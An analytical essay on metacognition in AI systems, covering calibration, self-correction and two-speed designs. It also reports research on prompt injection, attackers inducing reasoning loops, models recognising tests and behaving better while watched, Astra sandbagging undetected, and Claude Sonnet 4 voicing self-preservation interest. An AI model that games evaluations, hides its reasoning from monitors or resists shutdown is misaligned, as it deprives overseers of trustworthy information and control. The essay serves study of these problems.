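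Even a general anomaly alarm could start the metacognitive loop, but one that misses four out of five injections works poorly. A model that confuses an internal fault with an odd input would also struggle to diagnose what went wrong.

These experiments use an artificial disturbance, so they don't show whether models notice the changes a distribution shift causes in their own processing. Engineers who can inject a pattern can also read the model's internal activity directly, as *SAFE*'s failure detector did for robot policies.

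### Forecasting one's own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before trying it. In the first test, which used 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family.

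In the second test, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for a programming task. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted.

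GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting roughly half the contracts by the fifth one. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. To see why caution helps, suppose a model's estimates of its chances are all 30 points too high. A task with a true chance of 40% looks like 70%, so the model expects to gain 40 cents on average but actually loses 20. If it learns from experience to accept only tasks it rates above 80%, it will avoid this loss even though its estimates are no more accurate.

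In the third test, models tried to repair faults in real software, using up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new forecast after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

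When Barkan and colleagues asked the models to reflect on their finished work, several Sonnet models became significantly better at separating their successes from their failures, though they were still overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) later reported the same problem in a Gemini agent, which predicted a 77% success rate when judging its own finished work but succeeded only 22% of the time. Adversarial prompts reduced agents' overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

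Barkan and colleagues used one kind of task in each test, so their results don't cover distribution shift. They also didn't compare a forecast with what several attempts at the same task would reveal. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) came closer to testing a shift by combining skills from two fields in one task. Suppose a model gets 70% of logic questions and 70% of geography questions right. If the errors are independent, it should expect to get both parts of a combined task right 49% of the time. On 112 combined tasks, each of the 16 models Wang tested had an average confidence above 73% but got less than 54% right.

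### Asking the model, sampling it or asking another one

Someone who wants to know whether to trust a model's answer can ask the model how confident it is, run it several times and check whether the answers agree, or use an outside predictor. Asking takes the least effort, but stated confidence is crude. Liu and colleagues' review of metacognition in language models cites a study in which over 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of just three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better.

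The review also compares confidence measures by metacognitive efficiency. This is roughly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, divided by how well it should given the model's ability at the task, so 1 is a good score. Stated confidence scored about 0.62 to 0.92 in one study, and the probabilities that models assigned to their own words scored about 0.85 to 1.05 in another. The studies used different models, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. Even a good score may mainly reflect how hard a question looks, a problem that *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also raises.

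Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly takes several times as much computing as generating one answer. It detects mistakes that vary, such as a date that comes out differently every time, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes an outside check for such confident errors. A second model reads the answer once, and the system measures how surprising each word is to it. The measure is perplexity, which for *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

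(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to the words of a three-word answer, the perplexity is about 1.2. If it assigns only 0.05 to the last word, the perplexity rises to about 3. The second model reads the answer once, and the first model doesn't have to generate any extra answers. The check works like a two-member ensemble, and presumably misses errors that both models make.

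Wang compared some of these methods, letting each hand over about 48% of tasks for help, and measured how often the model still went ahead and failed in fields where it was weak. The failure rate was 31.7% when tasks were chosen by confidence, 30.2% with recalibrated confidence, and 32.3% when they were chosen by agreement among repeated answers, so the extra runs brought no benefit here. Wang's own method hands over every task in a weak field. It left no failures, but this is true by definition because the measure counts only failures in weak fields.

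### Revising an answer without new information

Even if a model can tell that some of its answers are doubtful, revising them may make things worse. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *s*.

Suppose revision repairs 10% of wrong answers. If the model was right 60% of the time, this adds 4 percentage points to its accuracy, so revision helps overall if it spoils less than 6.7% of the right answers. If the model was right 90% of the time, revision adds only 1 point and does net harm if it spoils more than 1.1% of the right answers. The same reviser therefore helps a more accurate model less, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to spoil.

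In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its work without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the language models of the time failed to correct their reasoning this way, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) recounts. Researchers have since tried to train this skill. SCoRe (2024) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. S²R, a later method, trains a model to check and correct its work, using signals about both the final result and the intermediate steps. Such training could raise *r* or lower *s*, but it teaches the model about mistakes on its training problems, and the model may make different ones after a shift.

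Many newer models reflect on their own, writing out long reasoning before they answer, often with phrases that suggest second thoughts. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what such models do after they reach a first candidate answer to a math problem. More than 90% of their reflections confirmed the existing answer, which was sometimes wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what Nelson and Narens's students did.

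The models' reasoning may still be useful, because this count starts at the first candidate answer and would miss any mistake a model corrected before then. Reasoning clearly helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where earlier errors otherwise led to more errors. But much of the reasoning after the first answer seems unnecessary. Liu and colleagues cite a method that monitors signs of reflection and stops the model once its reasoning seems sufficient. It shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy.

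Stronger models may be worse at correcting the mistakes they still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li (2026) that divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. In that work, weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. A strong model avoids the careless slips that are easiest to catch, so its remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings. In the formula, *r* falls as *a* rises, which makes revision even less attractive for the best models.

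A more careful procedure can limit the damage. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a separate prompt for criticism. The critic must not assume that the answer is right or wrong, may flag only specific errors, and must not write a new answer. These rules should mainly reduce *s*, since a model that has to name a mistake should be less likely to change a correct answer just because it was asked to check it.

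How well revision works also depends on the combination of model, task and procedure. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* includes reasoning models in its tests and notes that these models have already deliberated when revision begins. A gain from further revision therefore doesn't show how much their reasoning training contributed.

### Feedback and fresh attempts

Outside feedback makes correction much easier. When a model can run tests on its program, it doesn't have to detect errors itself, and it can leave the program alone if it passes, so *s* is zero as long as the tests are right. Even learning only that an answer was wrong helps. In the interim report on the Second Chance Game, nearly all the models given this feedback did better than random guessing on questions they had previously got wrong.

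Reflexion, the agent that writes notes about its failed attempts, is a better test of reflection with feedback. It improved with practice on the household chores in Valiente and Pilly's study, while ReAct, which doesn't write such notes, did not. The notes probably helped a little, although the agents were tested on the same chores they had practised.

To credit an improvement to reflection, one has to compare the revision with a fresh attempt that costs as much. Suppose a model has failed at a problem but would solve it 20% of the time if it started again. A revision that repairs 20% of such failures adds nothing to what starting again would achieve. With reliable tests to pick out a correct solution, three independent fresh attempts would succeed

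1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the time. Reflection has to beat that figure if it uses as much computing as three attempts. The percentage of answers that a model corrects can't settle this on its own, whether in *First Try Matters* or in Li's comparison of weak and strong models.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025), which reports systematic failures on an open-ended task, examined whether models repeat the same category of mistake after reflecting. A model that understood its mistake should at least stop making it. If it repeats the mistake as often as it would by starting again without reflecting, any improvement probably comes from having another try rather than from reflection.

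### From a warning to a decision

A model can have useful information about its reliability and still ignore it. Wang tested this with 597 tasks that each needed skills from two fields. An earlier test had identified each model's weak fields. Wang then measured the rate of confident failures, which is the share of weak-field parts of tasks where the model went ahead by itself and got the answer wrong.

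| What the model received | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each field | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that used the scores to decide what to hand over | 14.3% |

Telling models where they were weak made no difference. Telling them what to do about it helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from them helped far more. Wang concludes that the problem lies in control, and that designers should build outside constraints instead of improving the models' self-knowledge.

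The last row exaggerates the benefit, though, because handing over a task never counts as a failure, even if the helper gets it wrong. The success rate of the whole system is a fairer measure. With a helper who was right about half the time, the outside program raised that rate from 37.3% to 47.5%. With a helper who was right 80% of the time, the gain would be about 25 points. The model would have got 39% of the handed-over tasks right by itself. The preprint's figures are also not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it gives 562 failures per 1,000 tasks without the program and 214 with it, a reduction of 62% instead of 76%.

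Wang's evidence that the models' self-knowledge was good enough is weaker still. The main index compares a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers with its accuracy when it answers freely, and includes no measure of confidence. Wang treats the index's positive values for all 16 models as a sign of overconfidence, but the index is an absolute difference, so it can't be negative.

Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their contract test, the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so on this evidence the fault lay in monitoring. The models were given different tasks in the two experiments, which may explain much of the conflict. Barkan and colleagues stated the cost of failure in dollars and asked for an estimate and a decision together. Wang's models received scores for whole fields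 and, in the second row of the table, no instruction about how to use them. A model may use a probability sensibly when the stakes are explicit but still fail to consult its record when they aren't.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Ackerman's Delegate Game also had an explicit goal. Some models were very reluctant to hand questions to their teammate, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. This was most common among OpenAI's models, and Ackerman suspects that the later stages of training gave them a habit of answering. Such a habit is a failure of control, and better estimates wouldn't remove it.

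Reviews published in 2026 generally support the idea of a gap between monitoring and control, but they add little independent evidence. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, say that agents need a separate layer that monitors a whole run and intervenes when something goes wrong. Their evidence that models fail to act on signals of their own reliability comes from Wang's benchmark. Liu and colleagues draw on a wider range of studies and conclude that a model sometimes contains information that could predict failure but doesn't change its behaviour in response. In one study they cite, a small outside network trained on such internal information improved decisions about when to use a tool.

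Training may narrow the gap, and Wang cites work in which reinforcement learning partly did so. Until it does, an outside program is the simpler solution for an agent whose tasks stay within known fields. But the program relies on scores from an earlier test, so it has no score for a new field and may have an outdated one for a field that has changed. The model's self-knowledge isn't much help there either. When Wang gave models tasks that required a skill without naming it, their confidence barely correlated with how well they had scored on that skill (average correlations were between 0.02 and 0.18).

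## Can reflection and self-awareness make a system less robust?

Self-monitoring can make a system less robust. The Maryland group's simplest monitor, for example, discarded a nearly perfect policy after a small change. Reflection also takes time and gives an attacker another process to interfere with. A system that has information about its own situation may behave well only while people are testing it. Accurate information about a language model's weaknesses does no harm, however, if the model doesn't use it.

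### More reasoning against attackers

An adversarial input is designed to make a system fail, so it is a distribution shift chosen by an opponent. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds examples of attacks to the training data. It has the weakness that worried the Maryland group, which is that designers have to foresee what the system will face. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that doesn't depend on foresight. They let OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks.

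In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. Other tests used altered photographs or web pages with planted instructions. For the same attacker effort, attacks usually succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many tests the success rate approached zero.

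Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without being told which of five levels of reasoning it was using. The researchers then tried the successful attacks from each level at the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before an attack worked | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
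| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Extra reasoning clearly helped, though unevenly, and people still got through at the highest level after about 23 attempts.

The reasoning in these tests was mostly about the instructions. In one published example, o1 considered giving the attacker's answer, then worked out that the request for that answer was inside the passage it had to ignore. This reflection requires hardly any self-model. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't make a vague law clear. When attackers asked for harmful information, they could often reword the request until an answer no longer clearly broke a rule, and extra reasoning made little difference.

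In some cases more reasoning helped the attacker. One attack told the model to multiply the right answer by seven. With very little reasoning the model failed to do this, so the attack worked better as reasoning increased, then began to fail. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those runs, and warn that attackers could cause such loops deliberately. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. A separate monitor could detect this by flagging unusually short reasoning.

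In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models. They forced each model to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time). With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. It also kept a secret in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

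The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. In the test with planted instructions, the share of one model's reasoning that stayed free of unwanted content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that *L* tokens include a harmful one is at least

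1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much harm a model's reasoning can do depends on who can see it and what the model can do while it reasons. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer is a refusal, while a passing mention in hidden reasoning may do no harm. But even hidden reasoning can be risky, because many models can now use tools while reasoning, and a model might send an email before it concludes that it shouldn't.

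*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, so a little training on attacked data should make later reasoning more effective. If this is right, reasoning helps least with the least familiar inputs, so reflection can't be relied on to make up for gaps in training.

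Developers still use adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra against an automated attacker, and that Astra's success rate against instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the training, but Astra also reasons before it answers, so the figures don't separate the effects of the two defences. A failure rate of 0.21% is low for a single attack, but if 1,000 attacks were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded.

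### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

Longer reasoning can make a model less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, it fell to about 80%.

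The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and got the question wrong. Revision did harm here, as one would expect when most first answers are right, because it can then spoil more answers than it can fix.

Gema and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up they told the model how much to reason, and in the other they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The most dramatic result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractions, came only from the second set-up. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that has already gone wrong may reason for longer. The result for Opus 4 is firmer because it appeared in both set-ups.

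The effect also varied between models. OpenAI's o3 resisted the irrelevant statements fairly well, and longer reasoning helped it with the computer code in the first set-up. But o3 did badly when the irrelevant material made the question look like a famous paradox. It did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, which suggests it was responding to a familiar pattern.

In another task, where models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them away from sensible assumptions and toward features that seemed relevant but weren't. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. That supports the sceptics of reflection, since better information about the task helped where longer reasoning didn't. But Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such failures, and longer reasoning did no comparable harm on standard arithmetic tests.

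Better training may remove some of the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about sound, longer reasoning made an untrained model collapse and gave no clear benefit to one trained in the standard way. Longer reasoning began to help when training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning. The full method also penalised unnecessary reasoning, and its accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always do harm, but the best amount may be small.

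Even good reasoning can take too long. Gema and colleagues measured reasoning in tokens, which understates the problem for a moving machine. If the delivery robot travels at one metre a second and its language model produces 100 tokens a second, the robot covers one metre during 100 tokens of reasoning and 160 metres during 16,000. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot sets its joint positions 100 times a second, so the same language model could produce only one token between adjustments. A self-model that doesn't use language can also be slow. The camera-based one by Hu and colleagues ran about five times a second, so a robot travelling at one metre a second would move 20 centimetres between predictions.

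### Fast answers with a slow reserve

A two-speed design tries to avoid this cost by reflecting only when a quick answer looks doubtful. IBM's SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is an example that Brodsky, in *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, describes through an interview with Francesca Rossi, one of its developers:

1. A fast solver, such as a language model, answers first.
2. A metacognitive module checks the answer. If it is plausible and the stakes are low, the system uses it.
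3. Otherwise the module gives the fast solver feedback and lets it try again.
4. If the answer is still not good enough, the module passes the problem to a slow solver, which often works through it with explicit rules.

Rossi says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough. Brodsky gives no accuracy or timing figures, so the article doesn't show how much accuracy SOFAI gives up for its speed.

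An invented example shows what the trade-off depends on. A fast solver is right 80% of the time and takes 0.1 seconds, while a slow one is right 95% of the time and takes 10 seconds. A checker takes 0.05 seconds, catches 75% of the fast solver's wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of its right ones. For simplicity, there are no second tries. Out of 100 problems, the checker sends the slow solver 15 that the fast solver got wrong and 8 that it got right. Now suppose conditions change so that the fast solver is right only half the time and the checker catches only 30% of its mistakes, but the slow solver works as well as before.

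| Design | Accuracy before the change | Average time | Accuracy after the change | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | 80% | 0.1 s | 50% | 0.1 s |
| Slow solver only | 95% | 10 s | 95% | 10 s |
| Two-speed | 94% | 2.45 s | 64% | 2.15 s |

Before the change, the two-speed design is nearly as accurate as the slow solver and takes a quarter of the time. Afterwards it loses most of that advantage, even though the slow solver could still do the job. It also gets slightly faster, so an owner who watched only the response times might think it had improved. The design is as robust as its checker, because an attacker who can make a wrong answer look plausible can avoid triggering the slow solver.

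The average also doesn't show that 23% of the original problems take more than ten seconds. That delay is acceptable if the robot can stop safely while it waits, but not if it is already sliding towards the kerb.

SOFAI doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Its developers call the checking metacognition, but a separate module does the checking, which is close to the separate detector that sceptics recommend. Rossi sees this separation as an advantage because a company can change the rules for a new country without retraining the language model.

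### Behaving differently in a test

Developers estimate how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. If the model has enough information about its own situation to recognise a test, and behaves differently as a result, the estimate may be wrong.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of this in OpenAI's o3 model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked more closely at where the behaviour came from in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog. They examined a stage of o3's training that rewarded it for solving problems. This stage came before any safety training and included no tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Between the start and end of the stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3's written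 reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of ability, the share that mentioned being in an alignment test stayed at zero, so o3 was not just describing every test as an alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about how people will grade or monitor an action. Metagaming grew even in a test where total reasoning stayed about the same. The model could also misjudge what it would be graded on. For example, it might correctly conclude that it was in an alignment test but wrongly assume that the test rewarded obeying every instruction.

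Does this reasoning affect what models do? Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the most direct evidence. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, it misbehaved covertly more often. When they inserted such remarks, it did so less often. But more awareness didn't always go with better behaviour. During the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant overall change. The later stages of training, up to the released model, had very different effects on different tests:

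| Test | Samples with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a programming task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Answering honestly when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Recording a value that breaks a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or only that it stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

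A small calculation shows how recognition can distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a rate of

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%,

which is fairly close to the truth. If a later version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1.9%. The model would appear to have become four times safer, although its behaviour in use was the same. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, good behaviour is the target and the move from testing to use is the modifier. A model that can't detect the move can't respond to it.

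Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seems to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. In May 2026, it reported a similar judgement about Claude Opus 4.8.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss much of its awareness of tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often tell them from real use without saying so. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests that it doesn't always put into words. Examining a model's internal activity can help detect this unstated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of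 Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview internally registered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. That figure and the 20.6% for o3 come from different models and methods, so they don't form a single trend.

OpenAI's card for Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its safety tests. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to do badly on a test without being caught, Astra could avoid detection. Testers who rely on reading a model's reasoning can therefore learn less from Astra's than they could from o3's.

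### Can a system know its limits but not its situation?

Detecting a test is different from estimating whether one can do the task, and a simple machine can do either without the other. The robot-failure detector in *SAFE* has information about whether a policy is about to fail but none about who is watching. A delivery robot with a location sensor and one extra rule could drive carefully on the test track and carelessly everywhere else, without any estimate of its driving ability.

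The language models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident about their own success, and Wang's models judged their skills poorly when a task didn't name those skills. Neither weakness seems to prevent a model from recognising a test, perhaps because tests often have obvious features, such as an invented company or a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

It is less clear whether a language model could know its abilities well without also learning much about tests. The two kinds of knowledge overlap in practice. To decide when to ask for help, a robot needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, where it is, and whether a person can answer, but not how its developers grade it. A general model, however, learns from text that describes AI testing at length, and o3 came to reason about tests without any training on tests of that kind. No published experiment seems to have improved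 a model's knowledge of its abilities and checked whether it also got better at recognizing tests.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by using a small module outside the language model to predict failure, and giving it only the information it needs for that task. The language model may still recognise tests, but improving the failure predictor wouldn't make the model better at recognising them.

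### Should self-aware AI be a red line?

Ackerman (2025), whose experiments found limited self-knowledge in language models, argued in an essay for a course on AI governance that self-awareness should be a red line, a limit that no developer should cross. His definition of self-awareness is much more demanding than the functional one used here. It requires a system to recognise itself as a separate individual that continues through time, to know its own mental states, abilities and goals, and to keep a lasting record of them so that it can go on pursuing those goals.

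Lasting goals are the part of this definition most relevant to safety, because a system with its own goals might pursue them against its users' wishes. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also raises the possibility that a self-aware system would reflect on its goals and change them. Earlier tests would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour, even if it had never recognised that it was being tested. The relevant evidence from current models is weak. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, but it was answering questions, not trying to avoid being shut down.

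Ackerman also worries about how people would respond to self-aware AI. He distinguishes self-awareness from conscious experience, but argues that an outside observer can't tell them apart, because the tests we use for consciousness measure self-awareness. In one survey he cites, 19% of Americans already believed in 2023 that AI was sentient. People could therefore start arguing about how to treat self-aware systems long before anyone settled whether they had experiences.

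The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding what to ban. Ackerman's definition includes knowledge of one's own abilities, and he counts well-calibrated confidence as evidence of progress towards self-awareness. Banning everything that leads towards self-awareness would therefore cover a model that warns a doctor when its diagnosis is probably wrong. A ban on only the complete set of traits would allow such warnings, but it would need a test for lasting goals, and a model that can detect the test might not show them.

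A second objection is that self-awareness is the wrong thing to limit. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the practical question is what AI systems can do. A system that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether or not it has a concept of itself. On this view, a red line should limit such abilities, which are also easier to measure. Ackerman's supporters could answer that the same ability is more dangerous in a system that can tell when nobody is monitoring it.

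It is also unclear whether developers could prevent self-awareness simply by choosing not to build it. Hobbhahn explains that in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the researchers removed examples that mentioned being tested from the data for one short round of training, but the model's awareness of tests still increased. A narrower rule might allow systems to monitor their own competence while restricting lasting goals and information about oversight. Engineers could easily apply this rule to a robot's failure detector, which receives only what they connect to it, but it would be much harder to apply to a language model that can work out from its tasks that someone is probably grading them.
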